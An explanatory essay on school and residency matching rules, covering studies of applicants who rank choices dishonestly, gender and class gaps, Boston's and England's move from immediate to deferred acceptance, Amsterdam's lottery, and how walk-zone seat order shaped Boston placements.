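*An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) reports a simulated match with 1,714 students from 25 US medical schools. The students took part in 2017, after submitting their lists to the NRMP but before the results came out. Each student ranked five invented programmes in a market with 50 students and 50 places. The best programme paid a $50 gift card, the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50, and going unmatched paid $5. The students saw these values and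 knew that the simulation used the NRMP's algorithm. Every student had some chance at every programme, so the only sensible list ranked all five by value.

In the experiment, 23.3% of students did not rank the programmes honestly. Most of them listed all five in the wrong order, while others left some off. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, against $22.80 for those who ranked honestly. Misreporting doesn't explain all of that difference, because each student received a random test score, and students with low scores both earned less and misreported more.

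Women were eight percentage points more likely than men to submit a suboptimal list. If about half the sample were women, roughly 27% of women and 19% of men submitted one.

Skowronek and He's paper, *Gendered Navigation of Advice and Suboptimal Behavior in Matching Algorithms*, tries to explain such a gap using "archival" data from an incentivised simulation of the Match and 66 interviews. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Fair Matching Systems Can Still Produce Unequal Outcomes, New Research Finds* (2026), says the simulation included more than 1,700 students. The size, design and shared author suggest that this was the 2017 experiment, so the two papers very probably analyse the same students and shouldn't count as independent evidence that the gap exists.

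The new explanation is that men were more likely to seek independent advice beyond the standard guidance. Students who did this understood the algorithm better and ranked more successfully. According to INFORMS, they consulted several sources, went back to training materials or watched explanatory videos. Many interviewees said their institutions had told them little more than to rank by true preference or "follow your heart". That advice is correct, but a nervous applicant may not follow it without knowing why it works.

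In the earlier paper, students who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were 12 points more likely to rank honestly, or 10 points after Rees-Jones and Skowronek controlled for other factors. Advice from fellow students made no difference after the same controls. These figures suggest that using the website explains only part of the gender gap. Even if men were 20 points more likely than women to use it, that would account for about 2 of the 8 points. Independent advice-seeking includes more than visiting one website, so it may explain more. But students chose whether to seek advice, and those who look things up may be more careful to begin with.

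Pessimism could be another cause. Students who overestimated their ability were about eight percentage points more likely to rank honestly than equally able students who did not. Rees-Jones and Skowronek suggest that such students also overestimate their chances, and a student who expects to get the top programme has little reason to rank a safer one first. A student might also understand the rule and still feel presumptuous asking for the best place.

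An earlier survey found the opposite gender gap. Rees-Jones questioned a separate sample of 579 students at 23 schools during the 2012 match, five years before the experiment. About 17% said their submitted list was not their true order. Most of them gave reasons such as family or location, which an economist would count as preferences. Only 5% said they had ranked strategically, and this was more common among men (7%) than women (4%).

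The experiment is better evidence on this point than the survey, because it observed what people did rather than relying on them to admit it, and the survey's gap comes from only about 30 people. Still, the claim that women misreport more in the Match depends largely on a single experiment.

Other groups may differ more than men and women do. In the NRMP's 2015 survey, 5% of US medical seniors said they had ranked programmes by how likely they were to match there, compared with 17% of independent applicants, a category that includes graduates of foreign medical schools.

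### Mistakes with real money at stake

Researchers normally can't tell whether a real list is honest, because they don't know what the applicant wanted. University admissions in Israel and Hungary are an exception, because applicants there can rank the same course twice, once with funding and once without, and almost everyone should prefer the funded version.

In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied the Israeli match for graduate programmes in psychology, which switched to applicant-proposing deferred acceptance in 2014. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions, and the organisers kept ranking lists secret. Every email from the system advised applicants to rank honestly.

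Of the 704 lists in which this mistake could show up, 137 (19.5%) contained it. About half of the 137 left out the funded place, although a pop-up warned applicants who had ranked only some of a programme's positions. Men and women did not differ significantly in how often they made the mistake. Applicants whom no department wanted were more than twice as likely to make it as the rest.

The mistake usually made no difference, because most of those who made it would not have won a scholarship anyway. Hassidim and colleagues estimate that between 3 and 10 of 130, counting returning applicants only once, lost a scholarship worth at least $2,050 a year. When they phoned applicants after the 2015 match, only 29 of the 53 respondents who had made the mistake admitted it, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they ranked honestly.

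Mistakes were more expensive in Hungary, where Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of college applicants passed up a free chance at a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices affected the applicant's outcome, at an average cost of $6,600.

Their earlier working paper, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, shows that the mistake becomes more common when funded places are harder to get. In 2012 the government cut the number of funded places in business and economics, law and the social sciences by 81%. Among school-leavers, the share of applications with the mistake rose from 5.5% to 24.7% in these fields by 2013 but stayed about the same in others. Applicants seem to leave out a funded place when they think they have no chance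 of getting it. This does no harm if they are right, but some of them would have got the place.

The Hungarian evidence also suggests that misunderstanding doesn't always hurt the disadvantaged. Other things equal, women made the mistake about one percentage point more often than men, but so did applicants from better-off families than those from poorer ones. When better-off applicants gave up waivers they could have had, the waivers tended to go to poorer applicants.

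### Does the gap make the Match biased?

Students' behaviour in the experiment seems to reflect their behaviour in the real match, although a ten-minute survey with a $50 prize is very different from choosing a job for several years, and students may have been careless with it. About a third of those who admitted misreporting their preferences to the NRMP also misreported in the experiment, compared with under a quarter of the others. Students who submitted suboptimal lists in the experiment had also sent the NRMP shorter lists, contrary to the advice in its training materials.

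It is harder to estimate how often misreporting changes a real placement. If 5% of residency applicants misreport, as in the 2012 survey, and this harms as small a share of them as in Israel, about 0.1% of all applicants would lose a better place. With the experiment's 23% and the higher Hungarian figure, the share would be about 4%. These are loose guesses, since mistakes about funding may harm applicants less often than mistakes about which programme to rank first. But even the low estimate is about as large as the effect Roth and Peranson found when they changed the proposing side.

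The algorithm satisfies conditional parity for men and women whom programmes rank the same way, but that standard takes the lists as given. A strategy-proof rule protects unsophisticated applicants only if they know that ranking honestly is best. When an applicant gives up a place by mistake, someone else gets it, so Rees-Jones and Skowronek conclude that men gain overall from the misunderstanding.

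If the gap carries over to real lists, the bias seems to lie in how the Match works in practice, not in its algorithm. That doesn't excuse the NRMP, which writes the instructions as well as running the algorithm. A doctor shouldn't end up in a worse job because they didn't watch an extra video.

### Better explanations and simpler rules

INFORMS lists several remedies that follow from Skowronek and He's findings, including clearer descriptions, repeated training, simulations and interactive exercises. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested some similar ideas on 542 people, some recruited online and the rest Cornell students. Each participant received one of five introductions, none of which told them outright to rank honestly, and then competed with three computer players for four prizes over ten rounds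 of deferred acceptance. Afterwards they took a test of their understanding of strategy-proofness.

| Introduction | Average test score | Share of honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| The usual steps of deferred acceptance, with practice | 56% | 56% |
| A full "menu" version of the steps, with practice | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
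| A short "menu" description | 71% | 59% |

The short menu description is essentially the argument about Dana. Other people's lists determine which prizes you could get, and you receive whichever of those you ranked highest. Your ranking can't change the menu, so you may as well rank honestly.

Of the people taught the algorithm's steps, 76% could then calculate an outcome correctly at the first attempt. But this group understood why they should rank honestly little better than people who had been told almost nothing. This counts against training that concentrates on how the algorithm runs. People given the short description did much better on the test, but the description raised honest ranking only from 48% to 59%.

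Partial understanding also seemed to help little. Participants who scored below about 75% ranked honestly around half the time, however close they came to that level, while most of those above it did so in 80% to 100% of rounds. Gonczarowski and colleagues deliberately left out direct advice, so the experiment doesn't show how well the short description would work alongside such advice. The NRMP could test the combination cheaply by putting both on the page where applicants submit their lists, which would also reach applicants who never look for advice.

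A simpler procedure might do more, but there is a limit to how simple a stable procedure can be. Economists call a rule "obviously strategy-proof" if people can see that honesty is best without reasoning through everything others might do. Rees-Jones and Skowronek cite a proof that no stable two-sided matching procedure can meet this standard. Giving up strategy-proofness might not make people less honest. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants were honest more often under a variant of deferred acceptance that isn't strategy-proof than under the standard version.

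Explaining why honest ranking is best also won't help applicants who misreport their preferences because a programme has pressed them to rank it first. Ando and Kitahara (2025), in *A conditional match rate anomaly and ranking pressure in residency matching programs*, think this is common. In the US, about 50% of applicants match at the first programme on their list, but only about 30% of those it rejects match at their second, and the rate stays roughly level further down the list. They argue that pressure explains the drop. A programme that wants an applicant can be sure of getting her if she ranks it first, so if she promises to do so and then matches elsewhere, it knows she broke her promise. In their model, pressure leaves the average US applicant about 0.8 of a place lower on their true list.

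This estimate is probably too high. The model treats all applicants as equally attractive to programmes, and applicants who mistakenly rank a programme first because it is likely to accept them would produce the same pattern without any pressure. In Rees-Jones's survey, only 3% of students said a programme had offered to rank them higher in return for a high place on their list, and three of those students reported submitting an untruthful list.

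Ando and Kitahara propose that the clearinghouse secretly swap some applicants' first and second choices at random, so that a programme could not tell who had broken a promise. In their model, this would reduce the average loss in the US to about 0.05 of a place. But the clearinghouse would have to swap the top two choices on about 46% of lists, while still asking applicants to trust that an honest ranking is best for them.

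## School places in Boston and England: giving first choices priority

Immediate acceptance, unlike the rule that now places US doctors, lets applicants gain by ranking their choices dishonestly, often at the expense of honest applicants. Boston stopped using it for school places in 2005 for this reason, and England banned it for school entry from 2008. However, the main study of the English ban found that it left poorer pupils in slightly worse schools relative to richer pupils.

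Three children, a, b and c, are applying to three schools, X, Y and Z, which have one seat each. All three children prefer X, then Y, then Z, and every school gives priority to a, then b, then c. Child c has no chance at X, so c's parents consider listing Y first.

| | Immediate acceptance, all honest | Immediate acceptance, c lists Y first | Deferred acceptance, c lists Y first |
|---|---|---|---|
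| Child a | X | X | X |
| Child b | Y | Z | Y |
| Child c | Z | Y | Z |

Under immediate acceptance, a and b apply to X in the first round, while c is the only applicant to Y and gets its seat permanently. When b applies to Y in the second round, the seat is taken, even though b has higher priority there than c. Under deferred acceptance, Y accepts c only provisionally, so b displaces c, and c gains nothing from the false list.

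Child b's parents could have prevented this by listing Y first, because b would then have beaten c on priority. If both families understand immediate acceptance, the result is the same as under deferred acceptance. Child b loses out only when c's parents understand the rule and b's don't.

### Sincere and sophisticated families

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) turned this idea into a general model. Sincere families list their true preferences. Sophisticated families know everyone's preferences and priorities, and choose their lists strategically. In equilibrium, no sophisticated family could get a school it prefers by changing only its own list.

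To describe the equilibria, Pathak and Sönmez rewrite each school's priorities.

1. The top group contains all the sophisticated students, plus the sincere students who truly like the school best.
2. The next group contains the sincere students for whom it is the second choice, then come those for whom it is the third, and so on.
3. Within each group, the school's original priorities still apply.

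They prove that the equilibrium outcomes of immediate acceptance are exactly the stable matchings under these rewritten priorities. A sophisticated student can compete for any school in the first round by listing it first. A sincere student always lists her real favourite first, so at every other school she in effect loses her priority to all sophisticated students. In the example, c moves ahead of a and b at Y and Z, and b ends up at Z.

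Each sophisticated student therefore does at least as well in the best equilibrium of immediate acceptance as under deferred acceptance. There can be worse equilibria, but they seem to matter little in practice. When Pathak and Sönmez simulated the model with Boston's lists and priorities, fewer than one student in about 3,000 had an assignment that varied between equilibria.

Some honest students do better under immediate acceptance. Suppose Y is c's favourite and everyone ranks schools honestly. Immediate acceptance gives Y to c and Z to b, while deferred acceptance would give Y to b and Z to c. Child c gains from immediate acceptance because b ranked another school above Y.

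The model also helps explain why informed parents might defend immediate acceptance. A sincere family that becomes sophisticated never does worse as a result, and the change never benefits families who were already sophisticated. Boston's West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members, met regularly and taught them how to fill in their lists. Its leader told a public hearing in June 2005: "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources".

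### Why Boston switched

Boston used this form of immediate acceptance to assign more than 75,000 students from 1999 to 2005. Parents could list up to five schools. The district gave priority to siblings and, for half the seats at most schools, to children who lived nearby. In its guide, the district advised parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools".

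*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) sets out the evidence that persuaded the district to change. When the economists first met officials in October 2003, the officials doubted that parents were gaming their lists. Asked about the most popular elementary school, the Lyndon, they said that some nearby families didn't list it first because they couldn't get in without priority. This suggested that parents were in fact choosing strategically.

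The lists for 2001–02 showed the same behaviour. That year, 151 families listed the Lyndon first but only 45 listed it second. At the Quincy, another sought-after elementary school, the figures were 187 and 35. Both schools had more first-choice applicants than seats, so listing either second was useless, and many parents seem to have known this.

Parents seem to have known this less well when choosing schools that drew from the whole city. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats and 618 families listed it first, but another 536 families wasted their second choice on it. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents considering a local school could learn from neighbours with older children, while parents looking further afield had nobody to ask.

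Mistakes of this kind could leave a child without a place at any school on their list. Among elementary applicants, 391 listed two oversubscribed schools as their first and second choices with no priority at the first. Of these, 38% got their first choice, about a third got a lower one, and 29% got no school on their list. The district sent those children to the nearest school with room, which typically had lower test scores than the schools they had asked for.

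Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues tested whether 159 unassigned elementary applicants could have got a place by ranking schools differently. For one applicant at a time, they deleted the oversubscribed schools from the top of the list. In 64% of cases, the child would then have got another school on the list, usually after losing only the first choice. Advice about ranking could therefore have helped many of these children individually, but the test can't show that they would all have gained places together, since each would have taken a seat from someone else.

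The Boston records give less information about who lost out. Children who went unassigned after such a mistake and stayed in the public schools were only slightly more likely than average to be black or to receive subsidised school meals.

Under immediate acceptance, between 77% and 86% of applicants at the main entry grades received their stated first choice. This made the rule look good, but the figures include any family that gave up on its favourite school and got a safer one it had listed first. When the economists ran deferred acceptance on the same elementary school lists, 73.7% got their stated first choice, against 77.9% in their simulation of the old rule. The district could therefore expect a switch to do little harm even if parents kept listing schools as before.

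In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended a strategy-proof rule, and in July the School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance. The district's planners said such a rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. This argument for equal access applies even if those parents aren't poor, because a child's school shouldn't depend on whether the parents heard the right advice.

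Laboratory experiments can test whether the rule favours more able players, because the experimenter decides what each school is worth to each participant. Basteck and Mantovani (2018), in *Cognitive ability and games of school choice*, found that participants with lower measured cognitive ability earned less under immediate acceptance and were over-represented at the worst school. Under deferred acceptance, the earnings gap was smaller and abilities were spread more evenly across schools, but average earnings were lower. The participants were students, which may matter less than it seems, since *Experimental School Choice with Parents* found that parents and students misreported at similar rates under deferred acceptance.

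### A private school in reserve

Families who understand immediate acceptance equally well can still face different risks. *How School Choice Systems Create Unfair Advantages* (Overfelt, 2020) describes research on this by the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Winnie van Dijk. They argue that families who can fall back on a private school can risk applying to more competitive public schools.

An invented example shows why. School P is popular, and a family that lists it first has a 30% chance of a place. School Q takes anyone who lists it first but has no seats left by the second round. School R takes whoever remains. Two families both value P at 100, Q at 60 and R at 0, but one can also afford a private school, which it values at 55 after fees.

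| | Expected value of listing P first | Expected value of listing Q first |
|---|---|---|
| Family with no fallback | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30 | 60 |
| Family with a private fallback | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 55 = 68.5 | 60 |

The family without a fallback sensibly lists Q first and so has no chance at P. This also improves the odds for richer families who list P. Under deferred acceptance, both families could safely list P and then Q, and if they had the same priority, they would have the same chance at P. The richer family would still have its private school as a fallback, but this would no longer help it get into the best public school.

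Better information wouldn't remove this advantage, because neither family has misunderstood anything. A test of conditional parity wouldn't detect it either, because wealth has already affected the lists families submit.

Boston's records are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Of the 115 elementary children who went unassigned after their parents listed two oversubscribed schools, 49 left the public system. Some of their parents may have taken the risk because they had a private place in reserve, while others may have left out of disappointment. Calsamiglia and Miralles reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical model where a school's quality depends on its pupils. When private schools are available, the best public school becomes more elitist under immediate acceptance.

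### The case for immediate acceptance

When many children have the same priority at a school, deferred acceptance usually has to choose among them by lottery, regardless of how much each family wants the place. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu had helped persuade Boston to abandon immediate acceptance, but in 2011 he, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda argued that it can do better in such cases. An article on school lotteries from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, explains their reasoning. A family that uses its first choice on a school shows that it is willing to take a risk for it, and immediate acceptance breaks the tie in that family's favour.

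Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each, and Ann, Ben and Cal have equal priority at all of them. All three applicants prefer X to Y and Y to Z. Ann and Ben care almost entirely about getting X, but Cal would be fairly happy with Y.

| | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z | Expected value, deferred acceptance | Expected value, immediate acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 10 | 0 | 33.3 | 45 |
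| Ben | 90 | 10 | 0 | 33.3 | 45 |
| Cal | 60 | 40 | 0 | 33.3 | 40 |

Under deferred acceptance, all three submit the same honest list, and a lottery gives each of them a one-third chance of each school. Under immediate acceptance, Cal does best by listing Y first, which guarantees a place there. Ann and Ben list X first, and each has a 50% chance of getting it. Everyone's expected value is higher than under deferred acceptance. Under any strategy-proof rule, the three would submit identical rankings, which don't show that Cal cares less about X.

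Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda also argue that immediate acceptance might help naive families, because strategic families avoid the popular schools and leave more room there. Suppose Ben lists schools honestly without considering what others do. Once Cal lists Y, Ben's chance of X rises from a third to a half. His chance of Z rises by the same amount, because Y is no longer available to him. Ben gains overall if he values X at 90. If he valued the schools as Cal does, immediate acceptance would be worth only 30 to him, compared with 33.3 under deferred acceptance.

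There is no general theoretical answer to whether honest families do better under immediate acceptance or deferred acceptance. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, studied large random markets where many students share the same priority. They proved that many sincere students can prefer immediate acceptance and many can prefer deferred acceptance, and that the same holds for sophisticated students.

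The benefits in Ann, Ben and Cal's case also depend on families knowing their chances. Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman surveyed 417 families from the 2015 and 2017 high-school lotteries in New Haven, Connecticut, which used a version of immediate acceptance. Chicago Booth reports that families were consistently wrong about their odds and so strategised poorly. In the researchers' model, immediate acceptance would do worse than honest ranking unless these errors fell by a third for ninth-grade places and by almost two-thirds for elementary places.

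One response is to keep immediate acceptance and help people use it. Basteck and Mantovani, in *Aiding Applicants*, argue that this may be better than abandoning the rule when it gives everyone a higher expected value than any strategy-proof alternative. The New Haven researchers tried to build an app that would tell families their odds, but decided a rule that rewarded honest rankings made more sense, and the city adopted one for 2019–20. The change seems right for a school district, since good advice about a family's odds depends on what everyone else will do that year.

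### What happened when England banned the rule

In England, giving priority to first choices was called "first preference first". In 2007, 16 of England's 152 local authorities used it for all their schools and so ran immediate acceptance. Another 49 ran deferred acceptance, and most of the rest had a mixture. Graham Carter, who chaired a group of London admissions authorities, had warned that under first preference first, parents "who get it wrong or don't understand, lose out". A new national admissions code banned the practice for entry in September 2008.

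Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2026), in *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance*, used the ban to test whether poorer pupils gained. Pathak had co-written the model of sincere and sophisticated families and had also advised Boston. The study treats pupils who qualify for free school meals as poor and all others as better off, and measures the gap between the two groups before and after the ban. The estimated effect is then

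(change in the gap in the 16 areas that switched) − (change in the gap in the 49 areas that didn't).

The subtraction removes national trends that affected both sets of areas equally. The result would be misleading if the gap in the 16 areas would have changed differently anyway, but the trends before 2008 were similar.

A January 2025 draft by Terrier and colleagues gives the estimates in detail. The "competitive" areas are the quarter of authorities with the largest share of selective schools, which admit pupils by entrance test.

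| Effect on poorer pupils relative to better-off ones | All areas | Competitive areas |
|---|---|---|
| Value-added of their school | −0.8 points | −1.3 points |
| Earlier test scores of their schoolmates | −0.03 standard deviations | −0.07 standard deviations |
| Share of schoolmates who are poor | +1.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Chance of attending a selective school | −1.1 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |
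| Own test results three years later | No significant change | No significant change |

Value-added here means a school's effect on a pupil's chance of passing at least five national exams at the required level, including English and mathematics. Before the ban, poorer pupils attended schools whose value-added was 10.4 points lower, and the switch widened that gap by about 8%.

The likely explanation is that parents had been afraid to waste their first choice. Before 2008, families generally had to rank schools without knowing how their child had done in the entrance tests. A parent who listed a grammar school first and misjudged the child's chances could also lose a good second choice. In a 2006 survey of English parents, 5% had not applied to a school they favoured, and another 5% said they had not listed schools in their true order of preference. Once deferred acceptance made it safe to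 try for a selective school, better-off families probably applied more freely, and poorer children faced more competition.

The effects are small and some of the evidence is thin. Only three of the 16 areas that switched were competitive, so the larger estimates may be less precise than they appear. Selective schools in the areas that switched lost 1.7% of their seats, while those in the comparison areas gained 3.7%. Across all areas, better-off pupils too became less likely to attend a selective school, which a change in competition alone can't explain. In the full sample, two of the weaker results are no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for fixed differences between individual authorities. Terrier and colleagues had no individual preference lists, so they inferred the change in parents' behaviour from where children ended up.

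The ban seems to have reduced poorer pupils' access to better schools, but it did not measurably lower their results in the first three years. Terrier and colleagues think this is partly because poorer pupils benefit less than others from attending a school with high value-added.

The rule also let schools game the system. In 2007, 35% of English schools could set their own admission criteria, and 32% of those used first preference first. In competitive areas, such schools were 16.6 percentage points more likely to use it when the nearest school was selective. Parents who wanted a grammar-school place but were unsure of getting one had to rank the safer school first or risk losing both. One witness told the House of Commons that schools using the rule were "sort of blackmailing parents".

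After the ban, such schools had a 1.5 percentage point lower share of pupils from the top tenth of test scores and a 3.9 point higher share of poor pupils than comparable schools elsewhere. The share of poor pupils at their two nearest neighbours was 3.5 points lower. The old rule had therefore helped some schools attract able, better-off children whose parents would otherwise have tried for a place at a neighbouring school.

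### How the rule can both hurt and help honest families

The English results look hard to reconcile with Pathak and Sönmez's theorem. In the model, sophisticated families gain from immediate acceptance, and in England better-off parents seem to be more sophisticated. For example, mothers with degrees were three times as likely as mothers without qualifications to use formal sources on admission criteria. Yet poorer children lost ground when the rule ended.

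Much of the difference comes from what families know. In the model, sophisticated families have complete information, so they never avoid a school that would have taken their child. Real parents have to guess. In the example of children a, b and c, a's parents might wrongly fear that a will miss X and list Y first, while b and c rank the schools honestly. Immediate acceptance then gives Y to a and X to b. Under deferred acceptance, a's parents could safely list X first, and b would get only Y. Immediate acceptance therefore helps b when a's parents misjudge a's chances, although it hurts b when c's parents choose their strategy well.

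Both effects appear in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which also used immediate acceptance. Terrier and colleagues cite estimates that honest families there had a 78.4% chance of getting their first choice, compared with 76.2% for strategic families, but only a 6.5% chance of getting their second choice, compared with 12.3%. Honest families were therefore more likely to miss both of their top two choices.

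Missing a first choice does less harm if the second choice still has room. Only about 31% of English schools were oversubscribed in 2006, so many families who missed their first choice could probably still get their second. Terrier and colleagues found no sign that the ban moved poorer pupils out of the weakest schools, though one would expect that effect if immediate acceptance had often pushed them there. In Boston, 36% of the families applying for the main kindergarten year listed an oversubscribed school second and had no chance of getting it.

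The Boston exercise tested whether one child could have done better with a different list while the rule and everyone else's lists stayed fixed, whereas the English study measured what happened when the rule changed for everybody. A child with a poor list under immediate acceptance can still face tougher competition once deferred acceptance replaces it.

Schools' priorities also affect who benefits from a matching rule. Boston ordered applicants mainly by siblings, distance and lottery number, while English selective schools order them by test scores, and better-off children tend to score higher. Deferred acceptance allowed those children to make full use of their scores. The equal-access argument for Boston's reform still holds, because families no longer need inside knowledge to avoid a bad result. But the English evidence counts against the broader hope that a strategy-proof rule alone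 will get more poor children into the best schools.

### Amsterdam's choice between better matches and honest lists

In 2016 Amsterdam adopted a lottery for school places known as random serial dictatorship. Pupils take turns in random order, and each gets the highest school on their list that still has a place. Honest ranking is always best under this rule, but a pupil with a bad lottery number can end up at a school far down their list. After complaints and legal appeals, the city added a placement guarantee in 2019. *One-sided matching under strategic reporting* (Tasnim, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the Amsterdam system, shows that the guarantee gave families a reason to misreport their preferences. The University of Amsterdam notes in its summary that if many families do so, the city may be unable to keep the guarantee.

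The thesis also examines rank minimisation, which adds up the positions of pupils' assigned schools on their lists and picks the assignment with the lowest total. This invented example has three pupils and three schools with one seat each.

| | Honest list | Place if all are honest | Place if Pim submits X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pim | X, Z, Y | Z | X or Z, by lottery |
| Quinn | X, Y, Z | X | Z or X, by lottery |
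| Rosa | Y, X, Z | Y | Y |

With honest lists, the best total is 4, which gives Pim a second choice and the others their first. Pim then moves Y up to second place, knowing that Rosa will get it. School Z now appears to be Pim's last choice, so giving it to Pim raises the total to 5. Giving X to Pim and Z to Quinn also totals 5, so a lottery has to decide between the two allocations. Pim has gained a 50% chance of X without risking anything, while Quinn, who was honest, now has a 50% chance of getting her last choice.

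Tasnim finds that to use this kind of strategy, parents need to know only which schools are popular first choices. They can learn this from conversation, so families with more information or confidence are likely to benefit most, much as they did in Boston.

In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, 324 parents ranked seven schools under one of three rules. Rank minimisation gave the average parent a school at position 2.35 on their true list, a large improvement on 2.84 under deferred acceptance. But rank minimisation ignores priorities, and half the participants had justified envy, meaning that they preferred a school that had admitted someone with lower priority. The share of parents who ranked schools honestly was similar under the two rules, at 23% and 26%. About 6% of the false lists got parents a better school than an honest list would have under rank minimisation, and none did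 under deferred acceptance.

Simulations for 10,131 pupils in Budapest, reported in *The cost of strategy-proofness in school choice* (2022), suggest that gaming would not eliminate the improvement. Even with many strategic applicants, average positions were still much better than under deferred acceptance. But the simulated applicants followed simple rules, such as moving an unwanted school to the bottom of the list. Real families could learn more effective methods, and a good average can hide losses for people like Quinn.

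Amsterdam's school boards have tried to discourage gaming by no longer publishing anonymised preference lists or the lowest lottery numbers that had won places. In *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice*, Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues tested whether openness encourages gaming by asking 140 parents to choose an honest list, a mildly strategic one or an aggressive one. The parents chose first without any odds, then with realistic odds that made gaming risky, and finally with odds that made it look attractive. The honest list was the most common choice each time, and most of the parents who strategised chose the mild version.

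Tasnim's thesis concludes that explaining the risks can deter misreporting. The survey supports this only in part, since strategic choices became more common overall when parents saw the odds. The choices were also hypothetical, and about half the parents had a master's degree or a doctorate. Still, withholding the official figures looks worse than publishing them. Advice about how to exploit the guarantee had already spread informally in Amsterdam, so secrecy mainly hurts parents who don't know anyone to ask.

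## Neighbourhood priority in Boston and New Orleans

Deferred acceptance lets families rank schools honestly, but someone still has to decide who comes first when a school is full. Many cities favour children who live nearby. From 1999, Boston gave them priority for half the seats at each school, but this made almost no difference because of the order in which the computer filled the seats. In New Orleans, by contrast, a similar priority seems to be the main reason Black children were less likely than white children to get a kindergarten place when both had listed the same school first.

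### Boston's compromise

Boston stopped using race to assign pupils in 1999. Many residents then wanted to give up school choice and send children to the nearest school. The school committee kept choice but cut "walk-zone" priority, which favours children living within walking distance, from all of a school's seats to half. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) quotes the committee's reasons. If every seat carried the priority, local children could fill a popular school. Some families had no school in their walk zone, or too few seats there. But the committee also wanted to recognise parents who preferred a school nearby.

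Local children's share of places stayed at around 50%. One would expect them to get well over half the places at popular schools, because they could compete for the other half of the seats too. In *Reserve Design* (2018), the published version of their paper, Dur and colleagues, including Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, explained that the cause was the processing order, the order in which the rule filled reserved and open places.

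### Why the order matters

Suppose a school has 100 seats and reserves 50 of them for local children. There are 100 local applicants and 100 others, and one lottery ranks them all. Assume that the two groups are spread evenly through the ranking. With no reserved seats, the school would admit the children with the 100 best lottery numbers, and 50 of them would be local.

Boston filled the reserved seats first, which works like this:

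1. The 50 local children with the best lottery numbers take the 50 reserved seats. These are the same 50 who would have got in without any priority.
2. The other 50 local children compete with all 100 outsiders for the open seats. None of these local children has one of the best 100 numbers, but 50 of the outsiders do.
3. Those 50 outsiders take all the open seats. The school has 50 local children, exactly as if it had reserved nothing.

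If the school fills the open seats first, the 50 children with the best numbers take them, and 25 of those children are local. The remaining 75 local children then have first claim on the 50 reserved seats and fill them all. The school admits 75 local children instead of 50, although the number of reserved seats is the same.

When the reserved seats are filled first, they work as a minimum, helping local children only if fewer than 50 would have got in anyway. When the open seats are filled first, the reserved seats add to the seats local children win in open competition. Both policies are sensible, but "half the seats are reserved" could describe either.

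Dur and colleagues point out that when the reserved seats are filled first, the remaining local children have two disadvantages in competing for the open seats. They are outnumbered two to one, and they have bad lottery numbers because the local children with good numbers have already taken the reserved seats. Drawing a fresh lottery for the open seats would remove only the second disadvantage. In the example, the 50 remaining local children could then expect about 17 of the 50 open seats, bringing the local total to about 67. Another option is to fill 25 reserved seats, then all the open ones, then the other 25 reserved seats. This admits 62 or 63 local children, halfway between the results of filling all the reserved seats first and filling them all last.

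Dur and colleagues prove that, under deferred acceptance, a school never admits fewer local children when it reserves another seat for them or moves a reserved seat later in the order in which it fills seats. Across a whole city, though, either change can reduce the number of children who attend a school near home. In one of their examples, a school reserves an extra seat and admits a local child. The child who loses that seat takes a place at a second school from someone who lives near it, who in turn takes one at a third school from someone who lives near that one. As a result, two children lose a school close to home and only one gains one.

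### What Boston's rule did in practice

Chains like that had little effect in the real data. Dur and colleagues reran Boston's school match for 2009 to 2012, using the lists families had submitted and the original lottery numbers. Their reconstruction of the existing rule reproduced 98% of the actual placements. These results are for the 8,333 applicants to K1, the earlier of Boston's two kindergarten years.

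| Rule | Children placed at a school in their walk zone | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 3,849 | 46.2% |
| Boston's actual rule | 3,930 | 47.2% |
| Half the seats reserved, open seats filled first | 4,570 | 54.8% |
| Walk-zone priority for every seat | 4,787 | 57.4% |

(About a quarter of applicants got no school in this round under any of the rules, which lowers all the percentages.)

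Abolishing the priority would have changed the placement of only 3% of K1 applicants, while extending it to every seat would have changed the placement of 19%. The corresponding figures were 4% and 17% in the second kindergarten year, and 1% and 10% in sixth grade. The larger effect of extending the priority suggests that abolishing it would have changed little for some reason other than families simply preferring nearby schools.

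Reversing the processing order had almost three-quarters as much effect on K1 as going from no priority to full priority. Dur and colleagues also calculated that if Boston had filled the open seats first, it would have had to reserve between 5% and 10% of seats to get its actual results. The policy known as 50-50 was therefore closer to 10-90 in practice.

A fresh lottery for the open seats would have helped local children less than the example suggests. When all the reserved seats are filled first, it would have raised their share in K1 only from 46.6% to 48.4%. It would also have left a few more children without a place.

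These simulations assume that families would have submitted the same lists under every rule. This assumption is more reasonable for Boston after 2005 than before, because deferred acceptance had removed the reason to rank schools strategically. Changing the order mainly moved places from one group of families to another and had almost no effect on how many children got their first choice.

### The end of the walk zones

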